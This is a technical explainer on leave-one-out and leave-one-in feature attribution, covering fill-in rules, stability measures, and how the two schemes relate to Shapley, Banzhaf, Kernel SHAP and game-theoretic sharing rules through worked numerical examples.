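# Leave-one-out and leave-one-in feature attribution: how the two schemes are related and how stable their scores are

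## What it means to leave a feature out or keep only one

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each feature of the input (a column in a table, a word in a sentence, a patch of an image) a score for how much it contributed to that output. Attribution is post-hoc when it is applied to a trained model without changing it. Many methods remove features and record how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, placed 26 published methods in this group, including the widely used LIME and SHAP. They described each method by three choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it records, and how it summarises the results as scores or a short list of features.

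The two simplest ways to condense the results use one feature at a time. Leave-one-out attribution deletes a single feature, keeps all the others, and records what the output loses. Leave-one-in attribution keeps a single feature, deletes all the others, and records how far the output rises above its level with no features at all. (Leave-one-out is also the name of a form of cross-validation that drops one training example at a time. Here it is a feature that goes missing.)

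Researchers still use leave-one-out on current language models. *Jevidence* (2026) includes it as a baseline that removes one unit of a document at a time and recomputes the probabilities of the model's decision. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies it to the record of an AI agent's work, scoring each component by how much the average per-token log-likelihood of the behaviour under study falls when that component is removed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) also uses leave-one-out as the reference for judging a faster method, and the method proposed in *Jevidence* is trained on leave-one-out scores. Any noise or blind spot in those scores therefore carries over to the methods trained on them or judged against them.

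### The value function and the two scores

N is the full set of n features, and S is any subset of it. The value function v(S) is the model's output for one input when the features in S keep their values and the rest are replaced by substitutes. v(N) is therefore the ordinary prediction, and v(∅) is the output when every feature is replaced. The output is a single number, such as a predicted price or the probability of one class. In classification, that class must be the same for every S. *Jevidence* holds the original prediction fixed across all deletions, so each score measures support for the original answer even when a deletion would change the model's answer.

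The two scores of a feature i are then:

- leave-one-out score = v(N) − v(N without i)
- leave-one-in score = v({i}) − v(∅)

Leave-one-in and leave-one-out scores are both marginal contributions, meaning the change in the value function v when feature i joins a set of other features. They differ only in that set, which is empty for leave-one-in and contains all n − 1 other features for leave-one-out. Shapley and Banzhaf values average marginal contributions over sets of every size from 0 to n − 1.

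### Filling in what is missing

Most models cannot run on an incomplete input, so computing v(S) requires a fill-in rule for the removed features. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) expresses the three common rules in one formula, where v(S) is the model's average output when the remaining features keep their values and the removed ones are drawn from a distribution q. Under a fixed baseline, q always returns the same reference values. The marginal rule draws the removed features from the data regardless of the remaining features' values. The conditional rule draws them from the data given those values.

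An example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose half the flats in a town have 40 square metres and one room and rent for 500 a month, while the other half have 100 square metres and four rooms and rent for 1,400. A model predicts the rent as 10 × area + 100 × rooms, which fits both kinds exactly. The input to explain is a large flat, the feature is the number of rooms, and the fixed baseline is a small flat.

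| Fill-in rule | v(area only) | Leave-one-out score of rooms | v(rooms only) | v(∅) | Leave-one-in score of rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 1,100 | 300 | 800 | 500 | 300 |
| Marginal | 1,250 | 150 | 1,100 | 950 | 150 |
| Conditional | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 | 950 | 450 |

With a fixed baseline or marginal draws, the two schemes agree because the model is a plain sum, so a room adds the same amount whatever the area. They disagree under the conditional rule because every flat of 100 square metres in this town has four rooms. Someone who knows the area loses nothing by not knowing the number of rooms, and someone who knows only the number of rooms can work out the area. The two features are therefore redundant in v because they are redundant in the data, even though the model's formula contains no redundancy.

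The right rule depends on what the scores are for. Covert and colleagues argue for the conditional rule, and prove that no other way of removing features keeps the model's partial predictions consistent with the laws of probability and the true distribution of the data. The marginal rule evaluates the model on flats of 100 square metres with one room, which do not exist in the town. But the conditional rule can give credit to a feature the model does not use. The model 15 × area − 100 predicts the same rents as the earlier model for both kinds of flat and ignores the rooms, yet under the conditional rule the rooms still get a leave-one-in score of 450, since they reveal the area. A reader who wants to know which columns the formula uses would consider that score a mistake. The conditional distributions also have to be estimated in real data, because nobody knows them exactly, and Lin and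 colleagues describe the procedures for doing so as more complex and error-prone. They note that the baseline and marginal rules are common in practice because they are simple to estimate.

In text, a word can be deleted outright, since a language model will accept a shorter sentence. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, delete the word and subtract the new confidence from the old. Some image methods instead blur the region to be removed. Covert and colleagues do not count this as full removal, because a blurred mountain still looks like a mountain and the output therefore still depends on pixels that are supposed to be unknown.

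### What the scores cost

With a fixed baseline, computing the leave-one-out scores of all n features takes n + 1 runs of the model, one on the intact input and one for each deletion. Leave-one-in also takes n + 1 runs, but v(∅) does not depend on the input, so a user can compute it once and reuse it for every later explanation. Methods that need the value of every subset take 2ⁿ runs. For 10 features that is about a thousand runs, and for 30 features it is about a billion, compared with 31 for leave-one-out or leave-one-in.

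The marginal rule multiplies the number of model runs, because each value of v with features missing is an average over many runs. With 30 features and 100 rows of data to average over, leave-one-out needs 3,001 runs and leave-one-in needs 3,100. Even without this averaging, n + 1 runs can be a lot. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* treats one forward pass per feature as prohibitive for modern deep models, where the features may be the thousands of tokens in a long prompt. Grouping tokens into larger units reduces n but makes the scores coarser.

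### Where the two schemes come from

In image recognition, the deletion scheme is called occlusion. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find out whether a classifier was locating the object in a picture or relying on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the classifier answered "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. A second picture, of a car, shows that the result depends on which number is used as v. The strongest feature in one of the network's inner layers responded to the lettering on the car, while the final classification depended most on the wheel.

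Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to language. They erased a word, or a single dimension of a word's vector, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. On film reviews, the highest-scoring words for their best model included "masterpiece" and "dreadful". Some scores were negative, meaning the model did better without the word. For example, "revelatory" scored −0.90 in a negative review that used it to praise one performance in an otherwise flat film. Li and colleagues used such cases to identify words that pushed the model towards the wrong label.

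Leave-one-in has been used less often than leave-one-out to explain models. Covert and colleagues list it as "include individual" and connect it with the ranking of single predictors in feature selection, the practice of choosing which variables a model should get. They cite *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003), which was written for fields such as gene-expression analysis, where a dataset may have tens or hundreds of thousands of variables. Of the 26 methods in the survey by Covert and colleagues, six use the remove-one formula and only one, the ranking of single predictors, uses the include-one formula. That method trains a separate small model for each feature, so no method in the survey computes leave-one-in scores from one trained model. Outside machine learning, *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021)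 describes both schemes as methods for crediting an investment result to the parts of a strategy, and calls leave-one-in "one-at-a-time" attribution.

The main text of *Explaining by Removing* is the better source for these formulas. Its overview table and definitions correctly pair occlusion with the remove-one formula, but an appendix of proofs swaps the two lists of methods and puts occlusion beside the include-one formula.

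### Removing an input is different from retraining without it

A separate family of methods deletes a feature from the training data and fits a new model. The best known is leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which compares the predictive performance of models fitted with and without the feature. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents an R package, also covers the inverse, leave-one-covariate-in (LOCI), which compares a model trained on a single feature with a model that has no features.

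Occlusion and LOCO differ in what they explain and in how they remove a feature. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) classifies occlusion as explaining the output for one input with a single baseline, and LOCO as explaining the loss over a whole dataset with retraining. A retrained model can make up for the missing feature in a way that a finished model cannot. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) objects to LOCO because retraining, besides being computationally demanding, produces an entirely different model, which makes its comparison with the original model doubtful.

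Li and colleagues found a clear example of this when they trained taggers and classifiers on GloVe vectors, which represent each word by 50 numbers, and then set one dimension at a time to zero. The 31st dimension dominated almost every task. When they deleted it and retrained, the 26th dimension became dominant. When they deleted both and retrained, importance spread over most of the remaining dimensions and performance did not drop. Both dimensions correlated with word frequency, and the retrained models evidently got enough of that information elsewhere. Zeroing the 31st dimension showed that the original models depended on it, but retraining showed that the tasks did not require it.

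*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that if a model is optimal for squared error or cross-entropy loss, the best refit without a feature makes the same predictions as the original model under the conditional fill-in rule. In the flats example, a linear model refitted on area alone is 15 × area − 100. It predicts 1,400 for the large flat, as the conditional rule did, so the rooms again appear to be worth nothing. Real models are not optimal, and with a fixed baseline or marginal draws the equivalence does not hold even for an optimal model.

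*xplainfi* dismisses LOCI as rarely useful in practice because it amounts to measuring the association between one feature and the target, for which better tools exist. This criticism is fair for retrained models, but it does not apply to leave-one-in scores from a trained model with a fixed baseline or marginal draws. Those scores depend on how that particular model responds when one feature keeps its real value and the others are replaced, which cannot be determined from correlations in the data.

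### Four features and two opposite answers

A small example shows how the schemes differ. Suppose the value function v depends on four features, A, B, C and D. It is the sum of two terms: 2 if A, B or both are present, and 3 if C and D are both present. With all four features v is 5, and with none it is 0.

A alone raises the output from 0 to 2, so its leave-one-in score is 2. Its leave-one-out score is 0, because B still supplies the 2 when A is deleted from the full set. C has the opposite pattern. Its leave-one-in score is 0 because it has no effect without D, and its leave-one-out score is 3 because deleting it from the full set removes the 3 that C and D add together.

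| Feature | v(feature alone) | Leave-one-in score | v(all but the feature) | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Leave-one-in gives the four features scores of (2, 2, 0, 0), and leave-one-out gives them (0, 0, 3, 3). The two rankings are exact opposites, even though both are correct and use the same model, input and fill-in rule. Leave-one-out gives a score of zero to features that duplicate each other, and leave-one-in does the same to features that work only together.

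The scores also do not add up to the features' combined output of 5. The leave-one-in scores sum to 4 because they count the 2 from A and B twice and omit the 3 from C and D. The leave-one-out scores sum to 6 because they count the 3 twice and omit the 2. Moehle and colleagues make the same point with two interchangeable features, either of which yields the full performance of 1. One-at-a-time attribution gives (1, 1), which sums to more than the full performance, and leave-one-out gives (0, 0).

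Redundancy of this kind is common in real inputs. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) notes that when two representations inside a network play the same critical role and only one is necessary, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Covert and colleagues warn that it can give near-zero scores to whole groups of correlated features that together matter a great deal. In text, Wallace and colleagues replaced the classifier's confidence with "conformity", the share of the most similar training examples that carry the predicted label. Scores based on conformity picked out fewer words, an average of 3.65 per review against 5.79 with ordinary confidence. But in a positive review that expressed its sentiment in four distinct ways, removing any one expression barely changed the conformity, so no word received a significant score.

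Such a zero is correct, since deleting A leaves the output at 5, and this is useful to know when deciding whether to stop collecting A. But it does not prove that the model makes no use of A. If a fifth feature, E, never changes the output, both schemes correctly give it a score of zero, but leave-one-out then does not distinguish E from A, and leave-one-in does not distinguish E from C. Dropping both A and B on the basis of their leave-one-out scores would reduce the output by 2.

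Computing both scores identifies all four working features in this example, since each has a nonzero score under at least one scheme. In other cases, both scores can miss features that matter. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise. Keeping only one feature leaves the output at 0, and removing one from the full set leaves it at 1. All three features therefore score zero under both schemes, although together they account for the whole output. Adding a feature changes the output only when exactly one other is present (context size 1), and neither scheme tests that case.

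### Three meanings of "stable"

Users want to know that an explanation is reliable. Researchers use "stability" for several different properties, and a method can have one without the others.

Run-to-run stability means that recomputing an explanation for the same model and input gives the same scores. The scores can vary only if the computation involves randomness. With a deterministic model and a fixed baseline, leave-one-out and leave-one-in scores are identical every time. Randomness enters when the fill-in rule samples values from the data, or when a method evaluates a random selection of subsets because evaluating all of them would take too much computation. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) attributes the run-to-run instability of Kernel SHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values, to this random selection of subsets.

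Input stability means getting similar scores for similar inputs. Lin and colleagues ask whether the distance between two inputs controls the distance between their lists of scores. Interest in this property grew after researchers showed that a barely visible change to an image can greatly change the explanation without changing the prediction.

Model stability means getting similar scores from models that predict similarly. The two rent models above, 10 × area + 100 × rooms and 15 × area − 100, agree on every flat in the town. Yet with marginal draws, the leave-one-out score for rooms is 150 in the first model and 0 in the second, because the fill-in rule tests the models on flats that do not exist, where their predictions differ. In this example, the conditional rule gives both models the same scores. Under a looser standard, models count as similar if they are about equally accurate. When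 many models of similar accuracy rely on different features, statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) separates this effect from stability when it breaks down the error in importance scores.

Experimenters mostly rely on three measures. One of these, Jaccard overlap, is the number of features that appear in the top lists of both explanations, divided by the number that appear in either. If one run names A, C and D as its top three and another names B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Ties can distort this measure. In the four-feature example, leave-one-out gives A and B the same score of zero, so the choice of which one enters the top three is arbitrary, and two runs with identical scores can have an overlap of only 0.5. Such ties are common when features are redundant, because leave-one-out then gives many features a score of zero.

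Rank correlation compares how two explanations order all the features. It is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when they are reversed, as with the two schemes in the example. It doesn't depend on the size of the scores, so a tiny change that swaps two features with nearly equal scores affects it as much as a large change that swaps the same pair.

The local Lipschitz ratio does take size into account, and it is the usual measure of input stability. It divides the distance between the scores of two nearby inputs by the distance between the inputs themselves, and reports the largest result over a neighbourhood:

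largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over inputs x′ close to x,

where φ(x) is the list of scores for input x. A low ratio means that the scores change slowly. Lin and colleagues credit Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola with testing LIME, SHAP and occlusion in this way. Since nobody can try every neighbour, the figure from an experiment is a lower bound on the true maximum. It also depends on units. With the small flat as baseline, a flat of 100 square metres has a rooms score of 300 if it has four rooms and 200 if it has three, a ratio of 100. Quote the rent in hundredths of the currency and the ratio becomes 10,000, with no change in the model or the method. Comparing two attribution methods by this ratio makes sense only after putting their scores on a common scale.

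A method can be perfectly stable by all three measures and still give useless scores. For example, a method that ignores the model and always scores the four columns 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a Jaccard overlap and a rank correlation of 1 and a Lipschitz ratio of 0. Leave-one-out has a milder form of this problem, because its scores for redundant features are near zero on input after input and so vary little. Sometimes the scores should also change between similar inputs. If a lender's model rejects every applicant with an income below 30,000 and accepts everyone else, two applicants with incomes just above and just below 30,000 get opposite decisions. An explanation that gave income the same score for both would be wrong, despite being stable.

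## The weights that connect the two schemes to Shapley and Banzhaf values

In a model with ten features, any one feature can join 512 different sets of the other nine. Leave-one-in uses only the empty set and leave-one-out uses only the set of all nine, so neither uses the 510 sets that contain between one and eight features. Shapley and Banzhaf values use all 512 sets and differ from each other only in how they weight them.

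### Averaging by context size

The context size k is the number of other features present when feature i joins. For each k from 0 to n − 1, let D(k) be the plain average of i's marginal contributions over all sets of k other features. A semivalue is a weighted average of these n numbers:

score of i = w₀ · D(0) + w₁ · D(1) + … + wₙ₋₁ · D(n − 1)

The weights are nonnegative, sum to 1, and are the same for every feature. D(0) is the leave-one-in score and D(n − 1) is the leave-one-out score, so each scheme is a semivalue with all its weight on the first or last term.

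| Score | Weight at context size k | k = 0, with n = 10 | k = 4 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-in | 1 at k = 0, otherwise 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 at k = n − 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Shapley | 1/n | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Banzhaf | C(n − 1, k) / 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 0.2% | 24.6% | 0.2% |

C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from the other n − 1. The Banzhaf value gives every set the same weight, so most of the weight falls on the middle sizes, which have the most sets. With ten features, sets of three to six of the other nine get 82% of the weight. The Shapley value gives every size the same total weight, so a set counts for more when few others share its size. The empty set gets a tenth of the weight, while the 126 sets of four features share another tenth.

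The two schemes therefore matter far more to the Shapley value than to the Banzhaf value, and the difference grows quickly with n. With 30 features, each scheme's score gets 3.3% of the Shapley weight but only about one part in 537 million of the Banzhaf weight.

A construction that the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1972 gives all four scores from one curve. For a feature i, let each other feature be present independently with probability p, and let f(p) be the average marginal contribution of i. At p = 0 no other feature is present, so f(0) is the leave-one-in score. At p = 1 all of them are present, so f(1) is the leave-one-out score. At p = 1/2 every set of other features is equally likely, so f(1/2) is the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value is the average of f(p) over all p from 0 to 1. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina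 and Zhao, 2026) estimates attributions by sampling points along this curve. It calculates the two ends exactly, because each end needs only one marginal contribution per feature.

Every semivalue is linear, meaning that the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of their separate scores. It is also symmetric (interchangeable features get equal scores) and has the null-feature property (a feature that never changes v gets zero). Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule, now called the Shapley value, combines these three properties with efficiency, the requirement that scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). The Shapley value weights all context sizes equally, so the reason to choose equal weights is to make the scores add up to this total.

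*FW-Shapley* (2025), however, calls the uniform weighting suboptimal for feature attribution. Liu and colleagues ranked features by several rules, removed the top-ranked ones and retrained the model each time. They could compute exact Shapley values in four settings, and the exact Shapley ranking caused the steepest loss of performance in only one of them. Their v is the performance of a retrained model, so this is weak evidence about explanations of a single prediction. The Banzhaf value can also be faster to compute for ensembles of decision trees. The running time of the algorithm in *Improved Feature Importance Computation for Tree Models Based on the Banzhaf Value* does not depend on the depth of the trees, while that of the Shapley algorithm it is compared with grows with the square of the depth.

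### Interactions explain the gap

The weights show where the schemes differ, but not by how much for a particular model. For that it helps to split v into separate terms, one for each set of features T:

v(S) = the sum of m(T) over every set T contained in S

Any value function can be written uniquely in this form. The term for the empty set is v(∅). The term for a single feature is v({i}) − v(∅), its leave-one-in score. The term for a pair is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), the amount the pair adds beyond what each feature adds alone. In general, m(T) is what remains of v(T) after subtracting the terms for all smaller sets inside T. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. A positive interaction term means the features reinforce each other, and a negative one means they partly duplicate each other.

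When a term with value m involves t features, including i, adding i to a set contributes m only if the other t − 1 members are already there. If t is at least 2, the term adds nothing to i's leave-one-in score, because the other members are absent, and adds m to i's leave-one-out score, because they are all present. The Banzhaf value gives i a share of m/2ᵗ⁻¹, because a fraction 1/2ᵗ⁻¹ of the sets without i contain all the other members. The Shapley value can be calculated by adding the features one at a time and averaging i's contribution over all possible orders. The term appears when its last member is added, and each member is last equally often, so each gets m/t.

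| Features in the term | Leave-one-in | Leave-one-out | Average of the two | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m | m | m | m | m |
| 2 | 0 | m | m/2 | m/2 | m/2 |
| 3 | 0 | m | m/2 | m/3 | m/4 |
| 5 | 0 | m | m/2 | m/5 | m/16 |
| 10 | 0 | m | m/2 | m/10 | m/512 |

The leave-one-out score minus the leave-one-in score equals the sum of all interaction terms that contain the feature. A large gap therefore means that the feature interacts with others, but a feature with a gap of zero may also interact, because the terms can cancel. In the earlier example, where at least two of the three features are needed, each pair has a term of 1 and the triple has a term of −2. Each feature belongs to two pairs and the triple, so its interaction terms sum to zero even though its effect consists entirely of interactions.

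If no interaction involves more than two features, the average of a feature's leave-one-out and leave-one-in scores equals both its Shapley value and its Banzhaf value. In the earlier example, where A and B duplicate each other and C and D work only together, the averages for A, B, C and D are 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5, which are also their exact Shapley values. Under this condition, two deletion tests per feature can replace a calculation over all 2ⁿ subsets.

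Owen's curve shows why the agreement stops there. A term over t features adds m · pᵗ⁻¹ to the height of f. Single features and pairs give a straight line, and the mean height of a straight line is the average of its ends. A triple bends the line into a parabola, whose mean is m/3 while its ends still average m/2. Simpson's rule, a standard formula for the area under a curve, corrects for such bends by including the midpoint. Applied here, it gives

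Shapley value = (leave-one-in + 4 × Banzhaf + leave-one-out) / 6,

and this is exact as long as no interaction involves more than four features. The formula doesn't make Shapley values cheap, since the Banzhaf value also depends on every subset. But it shows that middle-sized contexts hold the information that the two schemes lack.

Splitting each term equally is also a choice. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) question whether the usual axioms matter for feature attribution, and point to broader families of rules whose scores still add up to the total. One such family is the Harsanyi set, which allows a term to be split unequally among its features. An analyst could use it to give more credit to a cause than to its consequence, but interchangeable features would then no longer be treated alike.

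### The regression that gives Shapley values

Kernel SHAP reaches the Shapley value by a route that doesn't mention marginal contributions at all. It fits an additive model to the values v(S), one in which the predicted output is a constant φ₀ plus a score φᵢ for each feature in S. The scores are those that minimise

the sum over S of π(S) · (v(S) − φ₀ − the scores of the features in S)²

where π(S) sets how much an error on subset S counts. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that the solution over all subsets is exactly the Shapley value if the weights are

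π(S) = (n − 1) / (C(n, s) · s · (n − s)),

with s the number of features in S. For the empty and the full set this formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, an implementation handles these two subsets as hard constraints: φ₀ must equal v(∅), and the scores must add up to v(N) − v(∅). Efficiency is therefore built into the regression from the start.

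With ten features, each subset of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, about 70 times the weight of a subset of five (0.0014). The total weight for each subset size is also highest at the extremes, at 1 for the ten single-feature subsets compared with 0.36 for the 252 subsets of five. The 20 subsets with exactly one feature present or one absent have 39% of the total weight, although they make up only 2% of the 1,022 subsets with finite weight.

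The preference for extremes may look odd, given that the Shapley value treats all context sizes equally. It comes from rewriting the Shapley formula in terms of single values v(S) instead of differences between them. In that form, v(S) counts towards the score of each feature in S with the coefficient 1/(s · C(n, s)), and against the score of each feature outside S with the coefficient −1/((n − s) · C(n, s)). The difference between the two coefficients is

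n / (C(n, s) · s · (n − s)),

the same expression as the kernel except for a constant factor. Only this difference matters in the regression. Liu and colleagues give the general solution for weights that depend only on subset size. Once the weights have been suitably scaled, each feature's score is the weighted sum of v(S) over the subsets that contain it, plus a constant that is the same for all features and makes the scores add up. The kernel weight of a subset is therefore the amount by which its value separates its members from the rest.

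Both factors in the denominator are smallest when s is 1 or n − 1. C(n, s) is small because there are few subsets of these sizes, so each has to count for more. The product s · (n − s) is also small, which gives more weight to subsets that single out one feature. If one feature alone produces a high output, that feature gets the credit, but if five of ten features produce it together, it could be due to any of the five.

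Other weights in the same regression give other scores. If all subsets have equal weight, the solution is the least-squares prenucleolus, which equals the Banzhaf value plus a correction that is the same for every feature. No such correction is necessary with Lundberg and Lee's kernel, because Shapley values already sum to the difference between the model's output with all features and with none.

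### Keeping only the outermost subsets

*Shaping Up SHAP* groups subsets into layers. Layer 1 consists of the 2n subsets with exactly one feature present or exactly one absent, layer 2 of those with two present or two absent, and so on. It then restricts the regression to layer 1, where the solution has a closed form. In the following steps, inᵢ and outᵢ are the leave-one-in and leave-one-out scores of feature i, avgᵢ is their average, and Δ is v(N) − v(∅).

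For the subset that contains only i, the additive model predicts v(∅) + φᵢ. The true value is v(∅) + inᵢ, so the squared error is (φᵢ − inᵢ)².

For the subset that lacks only i, the additive model predicts v(∅) plus all scores except φᵢ. Because the efficiency constraint requires the scores to add up to Δ, this prediction equals v(N) − φᵢ. The true value is v(N) − outᵢ, so the squared error is (φᵢ − outᵢ)², which involves only feature i's scores.

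All 2n subsets have the same kernel weight, so it can be ignored in the minimisation. The quantity to minimise is then the sum over all features of (φᵢ − inᵢ)² + (φᵢ − outᵢ)². This equals the sum of 2(φᵢ − avgᵢ)² plus a term that does not depend on the φᵢ. If the φᵢ were unconstrained, the minimum would be at φᵢ = avgᵢ.

The scores are not free, since they must still add up to Δ. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ and setting the derivative for each feature to zero gives 4(φᵢ − avgᵢ) + λ = 0. The difference φᵢ − avgᵢ is thus the same for every feature, and the only common difference that makes the total right is an equal share of whatever is missing or in excess. The layer-1 score is therefore

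φᵢ = avgᵢ + (Δ − the sum of all the averages) / n.

This needs 2n + 2 values of v, including v(N) and v(∅), which makes 62 for 30 features.

An example with one triple interaction shows how the formula differs from the Shapley value. Let v be 1 if A, B and C are all present, plus 1 if D is present. The leave-one-in scores are (0, 0, 0, 1), the leave-one-out scores are (1, 1, 1, 1), and the averages are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1). The averages sum to 2.5, but the output rises by only 2, so each feature loses 0.125. The layer-1 scores are therefore (0.375, 0.375, 0.375, 0.875), while the Shapley values are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1). D adds exactly 1 in every context, but its score is below 1 because the correction for the triple interaction is split equally among all four features.

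Without the D term, D never affects the output, so its leave-one-in and leave-one-out scores are both 0. The averages of the other three features still sum to 1.5, although the output rises by only 1. Removing the excess equally again subtracts 0.125 from each of the four features, which leaves D with a score of −0.125. A user would wrongly read this as evidence that D lowered the output.

*Shaping Up SHAP* proves that its layer-1 score is linear, symmetric and efficient, but does not address the null-feature property. By Shapley's theorem, only the Shapley value has all four properties, so the layer-1 score, like any other rule with the first three, must break the null-feature property for some value function.

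### The same formulas in game theory

Game theorists knew the parts of this formula decades earlier as ways for partners to divide a joint profit. The equal surplus value gives each partner what they could earn alone and divides the remainder equally. In feature attribution, each feature gets its leave-one-in score plus an equal share of the remainder. *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles* (2025) credits the rule to Driessen and Funaki (1991) and gives "center of imputation set", or CIS, as another name. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two when v(∅) is not zero, because the CIS scores then add up to v(N) and the equal surplus scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).

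The opposite rule, the egalitarian non-separable contribution (ENSC), starts from the leave-one-out scores and again divides the difference equally. In the example with the triple and D, equal surplus gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 1.25) and ENSC gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). For every value function, the average of the two is the layer-1 score, because each rule corrects all features by the same amount and so does their average.

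Both rules can be far from the Shapley value when used alone. Equal surplus divides every interaction term equally among all n features, whether or not they belong to it. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) measures the effect by finding the mixture of the Shapley value and plain equal division that comes closest to equal surplus. For two features, the mixture contains no equal division. For five it contains 53%, for ten the paper's formula gives about 93%, and the share approaches 100% as n grows. This measure gives all possible terms equal weight, and with ten features 1,013 of the 1,023 possible terms are interactions. Equal surplus would be much closer to the Shapley value for a real model whose output comes mostly from single-feature terms.

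Averaging the two rules removes a good deal of this error. Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Axiomatic Alternative to SHAP for Feature Attribution*, derive exactly how much remains. For an interaction term m over t features, with t at least 2, the layer-1 score exceeds the Shapley value by

- m · (t − 2)(n − t) / (2tn) for each feature in the term
- −m · (t − 2) / (2n) for each feature outside it

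Both expressions are zero for pairs. For a term that includes all n features, the first is zero and the second doesn't apply, because no feature is outside the term. So only interactions of 3 to n − 1 features cause error. With 30 features, a three-feature interaction with value 1 gives each member 0.15 too much and takes 0.017 from each of the other 27. A ten-feature interaction with the same value gives each member 0.27 too much, well above its proper share of 0.1, and takes 0.13 from each of the other 20. Errors from terms of opposite sign can offset each other. Hiraki and colleagues also prove that no feature's error exceeds half the sum of the absolute values of the terms with 3 to n − 1 features. But finding those terms takes the same 2ⁿ values of v that the simpler formula was meant to avoid.

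Because many rules are linear, symmetric and efficient, some researchers use several at once. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, compute five of them, including the Shapley and equal surplus values, and call a feature a source of unfairness between groups if most of the five agree. This method can still wrongly identify a null feature as a source of unfairness, since all of these rules except the Shapley value give some null features a nonzero score.

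### FESP, a weighted mixture that depends on the output

Condevaux, Harispe and Mussard (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Alternatives to Shapley-Based Attribution Methods*, proposed another way to combine the two extremes. Their rule, FESP, stands for "fair-efficient-symmetric-perturbation". Liu and colleagues give the formula for the case where v(∅) is zero:

FESP score of i = w · v({i}) − (1 − w) · v(N without i)

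The weight w is the same for all features and makes the scores add up to v(N):

w = (v(N) + the sum of all v(N without j)) / (the sum of all v({j}) + the sum of all v(N without j))

The FESP score can be rewritten as v({i}) + (w − 1) · (v({i}) + v(N without i)). FESP thus starts from the leave-one-in scores, as equal surplus does, but divides the remainder in proportion to v({i}) + v(N without i) instead of equally.

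How sensible this is depends on the sign of the remainder. Assume that all outputs are positive. If features duplicate each other, the leave-one-in scores add up to too much, w is below 1, and the rule lowers the scores. Among features with equal leave-one-in scores, it deducts the most from those whose removal leaves the output high, which is reasonable because the model can do without them. But if features work mainly in combination, the leave-one-in scores add up to too little, w is above 1, and those same features receive the largest additions.

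The triple interaction without the D term is an extreme case. No feature does anything alone, deleting A, B or C reduces the output to 0, and deleting D leaves it at 1. This makes w equal to 2, so A, B and C get scores of 0, and D, which has no effect, gets the entire 1. Where features work only in combination, the formula can therefore give all the credit to a feature that has no effect. Condevaux and colleagues report that FESP and equal surplus produced better attribution maps than existing methods for image and text classifiers, possibly because image patches and words duplicate each other more often than they depend on each other.

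### Repairing the score of a null feature

Hiraki and colleagues wanted to keep the layer-1 score quick to compute without giving credit or blame to features that have no effect. They call their rule ESENSC, after the two rules it averages. It treats a feature as active if either its leave-one-in or its leave-one-out score is nonzero. Inactive features get 0. Active features get the average of their two scores plus an equal share of the correction, which the rule divides by the number of active features instead of by n.

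In the triple interaction without the D term, D is inactive, so the correction of −0.5 is divided among only A, B and C. Each ends up with 1/3, its exact Shapley value. The following table compares all the rules on both versions of the example.

| Rule | A, B and C each, with the D term | D, with the D term | A, B and C each, without the D term | D, without the D term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
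| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.333 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Equal surplus | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ENSC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Layer-1 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| FESP | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0 | 1 |
| ESENSC | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.333 | 0 |

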